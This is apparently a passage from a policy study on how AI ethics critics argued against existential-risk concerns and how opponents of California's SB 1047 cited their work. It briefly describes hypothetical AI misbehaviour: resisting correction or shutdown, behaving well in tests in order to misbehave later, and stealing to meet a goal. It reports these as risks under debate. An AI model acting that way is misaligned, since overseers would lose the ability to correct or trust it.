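On 18 October 2023 Bender spoke at a joint hearing of two subcommittees of the House science committee. In the *Written Testimony of Emily M. Bender* (2023) she called "artificial intelligence" a marketing term and asked members to talk about automation instead, because that leads to useful questions, such as who benefits and who is accountable for the result. She said that ChatGPT's only task is to repeatedly produce a likely next word, and that people make sense of its output as they do other language, by imagining a person behind it, although there is none. She compared it to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy with stock answers, and said that people who play with one soon learn to ask only questions that those answers fit.

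She went on to say that people who forget how much of the meaning they supply themselves end up worrying about fantasy scenarios. In her words, "Discussions of fantastical, malevolent, autonomous thinking machines are a deflection and a distraction." They deflect by placing the danger in the technology rather than in the choices of the people who build and use it, and they distract by drawing attention away from harm that is actually occurring.

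The point about deflection is the stronger one, and it holds however capable AI becomes. A company is responsible for releasing a dangerous model whether or not the model can think. But Bender described existential risk as the idea that AI might "become sentient and turn on us", which is not what most safety researchers fear. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual case, which does not require AI to be sentient or malicious. Somebody might use AI to make a biological weapon, or a very capable system might pursue a badly specified goal and resist correction because it could not reach that goal if people switched it off.

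Bender then listed seven kinds of harm: synthetic media polluting the supply of information; discrimination in advertising, search, housing, employment and the courts; exploited workers and stolen data; carbon emissions and water use; surveillance; cuts to social services by means of automation; and skilled jobs turned into insecure gig work. She asked for five remedies:

- Developers and users of automation should disclose it, so that people know when a text or image is synthetic and when software has helped to make a decision about them.
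- Developers should disclose what data they trained a system on and how well it performs.
- It should always be clear which person or organisation is accountable for harm that a system's output causes.
- People whom an automated system hurts should have some recourse.
- The government should pay for research in the humanities and social sciences on how technology affects society.

All but the last are rules, and the one on training data would apply directly to the companies that build models. The rule on accountability would cover harms of any size, so somebody would have to answer for a model that helped to spread a disease, just as somebody would for a hiring tool that discriminated. Bender did not mention licences, safety tests or any other limit on frontier AI, but she attacked the reason for having them in about two paragraphs of a five-page statement. A lobbyist against all regulation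 could quote those paragraphs but would have to leave out the rules she went on to request.

Two other critics who addressed members of Congress that year came closer to asking for such limits. Margaret Mitchell, who had joined Bender and Gebru in answering the pause letter, spoke to a group of House Democrats in July. In her *Opening Thoughts of Margaret Mitchell* (2023), she asked developers to state their goals before they begin, select training data carefully and document every stage. She called "general" models with values added afterwards "exactly the wrong direction". She was objecting to building frontier models at all, which goes further than most proposals to regulate them.

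In November 2023, the philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in testimony to a Senate committee that companies were offering safety in return for freedom from accountability when they warned that regulation would slow their work against existential risk (Vallor, 2023, *Testimony of Prof. Shannon Vallor*). She asked whether anyone would let Johnson & Johnson release a new heart drug without independent safety testing. Applied to AI, her comparison would mean testing before release, which many safety advocates also want.

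### How the claim about understanding has fared

In her January 2026 encyclopedia article, Bender still says claims that language models reason are unsupported. She suggests that the people who test the models may be mistaking a model of how words are distributed in text for reasoning.

This explanation works well for a vague paragraph, because a generous reader can supply the meaning, but it works badly for a computer program, which either runs or doesn't, and for a mathematical proof that another program can check. By late 2026 models write both. In 2023 Bender had called code written by ChatGPT part of the illusion, arguing that a human programmer reasons about a problem while the model only translates English into code. Whether or not the model reasons, comparing it to a Magic 8 Ball no longer helps predict what it will produce. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani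 and Narayanan (2026) reject predictions that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, yet they report rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to verify and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

Sceptics have a stronger case on open-ended work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a growing gap between the two kinds of task. When they had the most advanced AI agents carry out research and write papers, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the results. These were first results, and they plan to repeat the test with newer models. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) argues that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build superintelligence and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. His argument could be correct even if present models are very good at programming.

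None of this settles how dangerous AI is. Kapoor and Narayanan note in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that computer worms, which understand nothing, have done billions of dollars' worth of damage. Conversely, a brilliant system may do little harm if it has no access to anything important and its operators can stop it. The risk also depends on who wants to misuse the system, how closely its goals match people's, and how good the defences are. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. Better models are evidence against Bender's account of language models, but they don't show that people will lose control of AI within a few years.

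### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Bender told Congress that talk of catastrophe distracts, but she did not try to show it. Swoboda and colleagues worked out what someone would have to show. In their reconstruction the argument has two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment; it lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation; it lets companies frame public discussion around future risks; and it leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
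2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument depends on whether they are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take attention from present harm.

Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it prompted both the investment and the fear. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, including those that play down their risks. AI companies and politicians also addressed problems with existing AI. Google took Gemini's image generator offline in February 2024 because its historical pictures were inaccurate. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, and California's governor signed several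 bills on deepfakes and fake content.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. They grant that some trade-offs exist. Removing bias from training data, for instance, may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so they are not neutral. The evidence shows that politicians continued to act on present harms, but not how much more they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Survey experiments can test part of that directly.

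Even a sound version of the argument would not show that limits on frontier AI are a bad idea. It would also need the premise that the attention diverted from present harms matters more than any catastrophe the limits might prevent. Critics rarely state this premise, though *Nature*'s call to stop talking about doomsday depended on something like it.

Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, attacked the editorial on this point. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold would damage the seals on the booster rockets, and a NASA official answered that he was "appalled" by their advice. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure,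 while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might threaten everyone, Price suggests the accident rate of airliners, roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on risk.

So the burden of proof is heavier for people who dismiss the risk than for people who raise it. Price thinks *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to meet it. He also asks why anyone should have to choose between the two kinds of risk.

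One objection is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can block anything by imagining a large enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, but the strength of this reply depends on how reliable those estimates are.

### Too speculative to legislate on

Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are worthless for making policy. They argued this in "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy" (July 2024) and again in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor a precise model, so they rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of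 magnitude.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but doubt that capable systems will gain power over people. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, and its owner would then shut it down and redesign it. They expect organisations to test such systems on small tasks before trusting them with large ones. A system that behaves well in tests so that it can misbehave later is a harder case. They call such deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and point out that developers already look for it.

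They call catastrophic misalignment, in which a system does enormous harm against its makers' intentions, a speculative risk, by which they mean that nobody knows whether the risk is really zero and further research could settle the matter. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements resolved the question. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no amount of observation today can show whether there will be one.

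The asteroid is a poor argument for setting speculative risks aside, because astronomers could stop worrying about it only after they had measured it, and nobody has made an equivalent measurement for AI. Waiting for research is safe only if it produces an answer before the danger arrives. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects putting speculative risks in a separate, low-priority category.

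Other sceptics are confident that people can intervene in time. Swoboda and colleagues quote the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose advice on a malevolent doomsday computer is "don't build one." This advice is self-defeating as an argument against limits on frontier AI, because somebody has to stop the company that wants to build one. Swoboda and colleagues point out that the pause letter applied the same principle.

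Narayanan and Kapoor have a better answer to Price, which concerns the remedy. Suppose that a law reduces the probability of catastrophe by *d*, that the catastrophe would cost *L*, and that the law itself costs *C*. On a simple cost-benefit view, the law is worth passing if

*d* × *L* > *C*.

Price argues that if a catastrophe would be terrible enough, a law is worth having even if it lowers the risk only slightly. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that licences and bans on open models might raise the risk, because they would concentrate AI in a few companies and leave everyone exposed to the same flaws. In that case, the worse the potential catastrophe, the more harmful the law would be. The two sides disagree about whether such laws would lower or raise the risk, and neither has measured the effect.

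### Measuring the added risk

In February 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues published *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which proposed a way to assess the danger of open models. Anyone can download the weights of these models, the numbers that determine how they behave. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot take the model back. The 25 co-authors included many academics, as well as people at Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, companies with an interest in open models.

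They ask about marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology such as web search. They apply their six-step method to two examples: finding flaws in software automatically and making fake sexual images of people without their consent.

1. Name the threat and the people behind it. Hackers and governments look for software flaws, while the images come mostly from individuals and online groups.
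2. Describe the risk that exists anyway. Hackers already had free tools for finding flaws. People had long faked images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. Describe the existing defences. Software companies can run the same tools and repair what they find. Social media platforms can take images down, but the software for making them is everywhere.
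4. Look for evidence of added risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search for flaws with an open model. Open image models, however, had already let unskilled people make vast numbers of fakes, including fakes of specific people they knew.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the new risk. Language models also help defenders to find flaws. Image models run on a phone, so nobody can stop them spreading.
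6. State the assumptions. The first example assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools, and that better models will not tip the balance towards attackers.

They judged the added risk low for software flaws and considerable for sexual images. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six.

The method is a good discipline, and it identified a serious present harm, which is hardly a result an industry lobbyist would want. But it cannot show that an AI catastrophe is unlikely. Kapoor and colleagues say it leaves out risks nobody has thought of yet, and in a footnote they set AI takeover aside.

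The choice of baseline also matters because small increases compound. If ten successive models each raise the risk by 10 per cent, every release looks harmless compared with the one before, but the total risk grows to about 2.6 times its original level (1.1¹⁰). Kapoor and colleagues allow other baselines, so a regulator could avoid this by measuring every model against the risk in one fixed year.

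Their assumption about software flaws has since become less certain. In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders, putting schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They also conceded that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run.

Kapoor and colleagues asked governments to fund independent research and to intervene further only if the added risk proved significant. They also warned that open developers might be unable to meet strict liability or watermarking duties because they cannot see what users do with a model. Gebru and Bender had praised watermarking a year earlier, so the critics disagreed about how to regulate present harms too.

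In March 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI safety is not a model property* for looking beyond the model. A phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link, is itself an ordinary email. The danger is in the page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. The best defences are spam filters and lists of harmful sites. They also called policymakers' threshold for regulating a model, 10²⁶ computing operations in training, rather arbitrary.

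The title claims more than the argument supports. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss mainly misuse, and they make exceptions for material that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children. The phishing example doesn't apply to a system that pursues a goal of its own, because there is no user whose purpose is hidden from it. One reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues more modestly that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it. Narayanan and Kapoor still wanted outsiders to test models and the law to require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse, and they thought developers should bear some of the cost of harmful uses.

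### The rules that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose

*AI as Normal Technology* argues openly against the stricter limits on frontier AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reject "nonproliferation", their term for policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. Their examples are export controls, licences to build or distribute models, and bans on open models. They argue that the knowledge needed to build such AI is already widespread and that training gets cheaper every year, so governments would need ever harsher measures to enforce these limits. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's defences to absorb attacks and accidents, whatever their source.

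Narayanan and Kapoor support other duties on developers, including transparency requirements, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Several of these would be frontier limits if a law applied them to the most capable models to prevent catastrophe. They therefore oppose the heavier limits but accept many of the lighter ones.

They also argue that a liberal state cannot legitimately restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their experience, this concern motivated many of the scholars and advocates who opposed California's 2024 bill. The principle is attractive, but a government that declines to act also relies on a controversial belief, namely that the danger is small enough to leave alone.

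In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who thought AI dangerous enough to justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies may release. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it anticipates harm that nobody has demonstrated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. They recall that the American government once treated encryption software as a weapon and investigated a programmer for releasing it, though encryption later made online banking possible.

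By this time their position had softened somewhat. They thought that voluntary tests before release, done well, could give defenders time to prepare. But open models were only months behind the best closed ones, so they thought restrictions could provide only months of delay, which governments should use to build resilience.

The weak point in the case for resilience is that governments have built so little of it. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the federal government has taken no concrete action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and auditing. They warn that if policymakers don't invest in resilience, events may force them to adopt the restrictions anyway.

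By November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were taking seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They also criticised people who would preserve existing professions and institutions for their own sake, for instance by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Some AI ethics critics want this kind of limit on adoption, so Narayanan and Kapoor do not speak for the whole group.

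### Where the critics part from the deregulators

An opponent of all AI rules could accept part of each of these texts but would have to leave out another part.

| Text | What the opponent can accept | What the opponent must leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Bender, 2023 | Catastrophe is imaginary | Disclosure of training data, accountability, recourse |
| Vallor, 2023 | Companies use existential risk for their own ends | Binding rules like those for aircraft and medicines |
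| Kapoor and colleagues, 2024 | Duties on open developers need strong justification | Considerable added risk from fake sexual images |
| *AI safety is not a model property*, 2024 | Computing thresholds are arbitrary | Compulsory monitoring and reporting of misuse |
| *AI as Normal Technology*, 2025 | Licences and bans on open models do harm | Safety regulation where markets fail, incident reporting, taxes on AI companies to support journalism and the arts |

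The charge that critics inadvertently helped the industry fits Bender and Vallor best, if it fits anyone. Neither argued against a limit on frontier AI, and both wanted the government to control the companies more tightly. Kapoor and colleagues fall in between, because they asked for evidence before new duties were imposed and left open what the evidence would show.

Narayanan and Kapoor have repeatedly argued that licences and bans on open models are bad policy. A lobbyist who quotes *AI as Normal Technology* against a licensing bill is using it as they intended, so "inadvertent" is the wrong word for the help this gives opponents of regulation. The help becomes unintended only if the same lobbyist then opposes incident reporting or protection for whistleblowers.

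## Who cited the critics in the fight over California's SB 1047

Opponents of regulation had a good chance to use these texts in 2024, when California's legislature took up SB 1047, a bill to limit frontier AI. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. Companies, trade groups, professors and members of Congress sent letters for and against it. Many of the letters have footnotes, so readers can check who borrowed from the critics and what they borrowed.

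The best evidence that someone borrowed from a critic is a direct citation, which names the critic or points to the critic's work. An indirect citation, such as a lobbyist quoting a politician who had drawn on a critic, is weaker evidence. Often two people make the same argument without mentioning each other, and the similarity alone can't show whether either borrowed from the other.

### What the bill required

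The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. A company that spent more than $10 million training such a model further could become responsible for the new version. From 2027 a state agency would set the computing thresholds.

The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", which it defined as:

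- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- casualties or damage on that scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does what would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other harms to public safety of comparable gravity.

SB 1047 required developers to secure a covered model against theft, make sure they could shut it down, and publish a safety protocol before training it. The protocol had to set out the tests for the model and the conditions for a shutdown. Before release, developers had to run the tests, record them in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They had to hire an outside auditor each year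 from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. The bill also protected whistleblowers and called for a plan to create CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

The attorney general could sue. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could be up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a repeat, on top of any damages.

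In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called SB 1047 the bare minimum for effective regulation and noted that it would not require developers to get a licence. The bill therefore lacked the measure that Narayanan and Kapoor most object to, and it included two that they support, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. But it still regulated models rather than uses, and they generally think models are the wrong place to look for safety.

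The bill changed a good deal over the summer. On 2 August, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z (2024), complained to Wiener that company officers would have to certify risks under penalty of perjury, and that nobody knew what "reasonable assurance" of safety meant. Amendments later that month dropped the perjury clause and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Opponents who wrote letters before mid-August were therefore attacking a somewhat harsher bill than the one that passed.

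### Lofgren's letter to Wiener

On 7 August Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from San José and her party's senior member on the House science committee, asked the legislature to put the bill aside for further study. Most of her letter, which House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, is about immature testing standards, open models and the Californian economy. But she also wrote that the bill was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored demonstrable risks such as misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes made without consent, environmental impacts and lost jobs.

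Lofgren's contrast between hypothetical and demonstrable risks is close to the critics' distraction argument, applied to a particular bill, but she gave no source for it. In the next sentence, she wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models. For that claim she cited the critics directly, and her first footnote is to the paper on open models by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues.

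The citation is partly fair, because Kapoor and colleagues had found most earlier studies of misuse incomplete. But they assessed only the risk that open models add, and SB 1047 covered closed models too. Incomplete studies also leave the size of a risk unknown. Lofgren called the risk hypothetical because of a gap that Kapoor and colleagues had wanted better research to fill.

The bill contained a crude version of Kapoor and colleagues' marginal-risk test. In the final text, harm didn't count as critical if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. A developer would therefore not have been responsible if its chatbot repeated a published recipe for a poison. Kapoor and colleagues would have wanted a broader test, since the clause compares a model only with public information and ignores how well people can defend themselves. Someone who liked their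 paper could have asked Wiener to strengthen the clause.

Lofgren was not one of the deregulatory opponents. She wrote that she firmly supported rules against demonstrable risks, and she liked the bill's whistleblower and CalCompute provisions. Her list of harms also reads as if it came from AI ethics. It includes environmental harm, which technology lobbyists don't usually raise, and Bender had listed carbon emissions and water use for the same committee ten months earlier.

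### Wiener's reply

Wiener answered on 11 August, denying that the bill was about existential risk. He complained that opponents kept bringing up *The Terminator* when the bill dealt with new pathogens and with cyberattacks that could shut down a power grid or the banks. National security officials took these dangers seriously, and the leading AI companies had acknowledged them.

He was mostly right about his own bill. A developer could have accepted all of it without believing that AI might exterminate anybody. But he understated the part about autonomy. The third kind of critical harm involved a model acting largely on its own, and the bill would have required developers to report autonomous behaviour that raised the risk of critical harm. Those clauses covered a limited form of the loss of control that safety researchers fear.

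Wiener's better argument was that it made little sense to fault SB 1047 for leaving out deepfakes, because California's legislature takes bills one at a time, while Congress often bundles many proposals into one law. He listed nine other AI bills then before the legislature, on deepfakes, election deception, discrimination by automated decisions, and labels for synthetic media. He added that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 were also fighting some or all of those bills.

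The distraction argument has a serious problem in this case, because the same legislators were working on bills to regulate AI's present harms in the same session. The argument holds only if SB 1047 took time or votes from those bills, and Lofgren offered no evidence that it did.

Gandhi made much the same reply in *Setting the Record Straight* for Encode Justice, the youth group that co-sponsored the bill. Gandhi called the choice between short-term and long-term risks a "false dichotomy" and wrote that members of Congress were echoing industry talking points. They were doing so on open models and the state's economy. But Lofgren's footnote on hypothetical risk cites a paper by mostly academic researchers, although some of them worked for Meta and other companies.

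Lofgren also made some claims that the bill's final text doesn't support. She wrote that companies would have to follow federal guidance that did not yet exist. The final bill required them only to "consider" the guidance, a draft of which had come out in July. She also feared that a developer could shut down an open model that other businesses had built products on, but the final bill's shutdown requirement covered only models under the developer's control.

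She was not persuaded. On 15 August she and seven other Democrats from California's delegation, including Ro Khanna and Anna Eshoo, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their version of the contrast, which now counted "extreme misuse scenarios" as hypothetical, along with existential risks. They may have added misuse in response to Wiener, so that if he said the bill was about misuse, they could call that far-fetched too.

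### The letter to the Speaker

Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the State Assembly, about the amended bill. They called the amendments great improvements and praised the new public reporting duties, but still wanted the Assembly to reject the bill. The letter is the strongest evidence that politicians used the critics' work, because its footnotes cite Bender by name.

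They mentioned the fifteen hearings on AI risk that the science committee had held since 2019. In the footnote, they added that testimony in October 2023 "directly contradicted many of the assumptions underpinning SB 1047" and cited Bender, but didn't specify which assumptions.

It is hard to find many people who cited the critics in the fight over SB 1047. Bender had told the committee that malevolent, autonomous thinking machines were a fantasy. That bears on the bill's third kind of critical harm, but not very directly, since a program can damage a power grid without thinking or bearing malice. She did not discuss whether a person could use a language model to make a weapon or attack a hospital's computers. Her argument doesn't easily extend to those uses, because a machine for producing likely words can still give useful help when the likely next words in a set of instructions are the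 correct ones, as they often are.

Lofgren and Eshoo also left out Bender's request that it always be clear who is accountable when a system's output causes harm. SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care that critical harms could be traced to their models, and it let the state sue them. Bender may well have disliked the bill for other reasons, but her testimony on accountability supports the bill at least as well as it supports the bill's opponents.

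Their next two footnotes back up a claim that AI safety researchers disagree about the scope and definitions of their field. One cites "Concrete problems in AI Safety, revisited" (2020) by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, who looked at real failures of deployed AI systems. They argued that the safety field's vocabulary captured only some of what had gone wrong and needed to include the people and institutions around a system. The paper does support the claim of disagreement, but its case for a wider idea of safety doesn't imply that legislators should wait.

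The other footnote cites Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo's "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023). None of the three is known as an AI ethics critic. Earlier researchers had reported that some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the suddenness often comes from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. A test that gives credit only for a perfect answer has an expected score of

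*p*¹⁰.

If larger models raise *p* in even steps from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises from about 0.1 per cent to 3 per cent to 35 per cent. The ability seems to appear suddenly, although the models have improved steadily.

Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that this analysis by Schaeffer and colleagues had "debunked" a report of emergent capabilities and "sparks of artificial general intelligence". The second phrase comes from a different paper, by Microsoft researchers who had experimented with GPT-4, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not set out to refute that paper. More importantly, their result doesn't show that models lack these abilities. If dangerous abilities grow smoothly, developers can see them coming, which makes a law requiring tests for them more practical.

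The fourth citation is to Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, whose joint statement of October 2023 defended openness as a route to safe AI. Lofgren and Eshoo cited it to support that argument, but conceded that bad actors can abuse open models. Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, told Roll Call that Mozilla opposed SB 1047 but supported regulation in general.

One passage without a footnote also resembles the critics' arguments. In it, Lofgren and Eshoo wanted the federal government to control the physical tools needed to make weapons instead of the models. Narayanan and Kapoor had reasoned the same way about phishing emails. But biosecurity specialists have long recommended controls on materials and equipment, so the resemblance doesn't prove that Lofgren and Eshoo took the idea from the critics.

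The two members said that they relied heavily on the committee's professional staff, who were in constant touch with academics, civil society groups, companies, open-source developers and venture capitalists. Any of these groups could have suggested the argument, and the staff could have found sources to cite for it afterwards.

They also treated disagreement among researchers as a reason to wait. The signatories of the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* also disagreed about the risks and the bill, but they all wanted Newsom to sign it. Their letter was about as close as the dispute came to the incompletely theorized agreement that Stix and Maas had recommended.

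### What the trade groups picked up

The California Chamber of Commerce, which led a coalition of business groups against the bill, published long extracts from Lofgren's letter within two days (CalChamber 2024). The extracts included the whole sentence on hypothetical and demonstrable risks. An industry group did therefore pass on the distraction argument, but its link to the critics was indirect at best. Lofgren had given no source for that sentence, and CalChamber left out the next one, which had the footnote to Kapoor and colleagues, so its article did not mention any AI ethics critics.

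CalChamber put more weight on scientists who objected on other grounds. It gave the most space to Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who feared the bill would harm open models, universities and small companies. It also quoted researchers from several California universities who called AI risk forecasting unscientific. Narayanan and Kapoor had made the same criticism in more detail in July, but the extracts don't mention them.

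On 22 August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) cited Lofgren's letter and a statement by Khanna, but only for their concern about the bill's "vast scope". The chamber's other objections were economic. It didn't mention hypothetical risks or deepfakes.

Five days later a coalition that included the trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote to Newsom. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), the coalition quoted the eight Democrats' point that developers can't fully control what people do with their products. It also called the harms in the bill "entirely theoretical". That was the obvious place to cite Lofgren, Bender or Kapoor, but the coalition cited none of them. It quoted a ScienceDaily summary of a study that concluded that language models can't acquire new skills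 independently and so "pose no existential threat to humanity". Even if that is true, it has little bearing on a bill about weapons and cyberattacks, because a model that can't acquire new skills independently can still help a person learn to build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

Other trade groups cited the eight Democrats as the bill reached Newsom's desk. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and communications companies, named the eight and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, in a public statement as people who had raised the alarm. The software and consumer technology associations, SIIA and CTA (2024), cited the eight on start-ups and scientific development in a letter to Newsom. The two associations also wrote that the measurement of AI safety was still in its infancy. The eight had written nearly the same thing about its methods, but the phrase is too common to be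 much evidence of borrowing.

One source in the coalition's footnotes contains the distraction argument. To show that many Californian technologists opposed the bill, the coalition cited *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*, a compilation by Context Fund, one of its members. Ng also recommended the compilation to readers in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*. Its long list of quotations includes, near the end and next to those from other members of Congress, Lofgren's sentence that a focus on hypothetical risks cast doubt on the bill's value against real harms. Neither the coalition nor Ng drew attention to her argument.

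Lofgren was useful to most of these groups because she is a Democrat, like Newsom, the bill's author and many of its supporters. A trade group that could cite eight Democratic members of Congress, some of them known for criticising technology companies, no longer looked like an industry asking for a favour. The R Street Institute had tried something similar in its earlier *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047*, which named the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, among the supporters of open-source AI. If opponents relied on anyone's independence from the industry in August, it was mainly the politicians' and only very indirectly the professors'.

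### Borrowing straight from the critics

Other opponents cited the critics directly. The clearest case is Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor who once led Google Brain, an AI research group at Google. Ng (2024), in *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California's Proposed AI Law is Bad*, compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that a law making motor makers liable for bombs would also put an end to blenders. He wrote that safety is a property of applications, "as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have pointed out".

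Ng cited Narayanan and Kapoor directly and represented their main point reasonably well. But he went further than they had, concluding that regulators should leave the technology alone and regulate what people make with it. Narayanan and Kapoor still wanted some duties for the companies that build and host models. Those duties don't fit the motor comparison very well, since motor manufacturers aren't expected to monitor what their customers build.

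Ng also mentions that he had argued for regulating applications before, so he evidently did not get the idea from Narayanan and Kapoor. He did get a neat wording of it from them, and he could cite two Princeton researchers whom people who distrust the industry took seriously.

The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* probably also borrows directly from Kapoor and colleagues' paper. The alliance, whose members include IBM and Meta, argued that open models are safer because more people can inspect them, and said that "twenty-five leading AI experts" from industry, academia and civil society shared this view. Kapoor and colleagues' paper has 25 authors from the same three sectors, and they are very likely the experts the alliance meant. If so, the alliance used the parts of the paper that favoured open models and left out its finding on fake sexual images. The alliance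 asked legislators to focus on how models are used, particularly in high-risk applications, rather than on how they are developed.

The most revealing case came in December 2024, too late to affect the bill, when a16z republished a *Fortune* essay by its partner Martin Casado. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) proposed that the government regulate only the marginal risk of AI. He credited this approach to "a number of the top AI academics" but did not name them in the text. Kapoor and colleagues had focused their paper on marginal risk ten months earlier, so they are the most likely source.

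Casado changed the meaning of marginal risk, however. For Kapoor and colleagues, it is whatever a model adds to existing dangers, large or small. Casado defines it as a new class of risk that requires a "paradigmatic shift" in policy. Fake sexual images are a serious marginal risk under the first definition, because the software makes an old abuse much easier, but they might not count under Casado's, because the abuse isn't new. He also calls AI "tremendously safe" and mocks the fear that deepfakes would distort the presidential election. He was answering people worried about jobs, copyright and social media as well as extinction. Of all these documents, his essay fits the charge best, because an investor takes a concept from scholars who worry about present harms and uses it against AI regulation in general.

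| Document | What its writers took | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| House Science Committee Democrats, 7 August | Kapoor and colleagues on the lack of evidence | Direct citation |
| House Science Committee Democrats, 7 August | Hypothetical against demonstrable risks | Similarity without citation |
| Lofgren and Eshoo, 19 August | Bender's testimony; Raji and Dobbe | Direct citation |
| Ng, *Blenders Versus Bombs* | Narayanan and Kapoor on models and safety | Direct citation |
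| AI Alliance | 25 unnamed experts on openness | Probably direct citation |
| Casado, December | Marginal risk, from unnamed academics | Probably direct citation |
| CalChamber, 9 August | Lofgren's contrast between risks | Citation at one remove |
| Context Fund | Lofgren's contrast between risks | Citation at one remove |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 22 August | Lofgren and Khanna on scope | No critic's argument |
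| R Street Institute, 27 August | The eight Democrats on end users | No critic's argument |
| SIIA and CTA, 30 August | The eight Democrats on the economy | No critic's argument |

### Where else the argument could have come from

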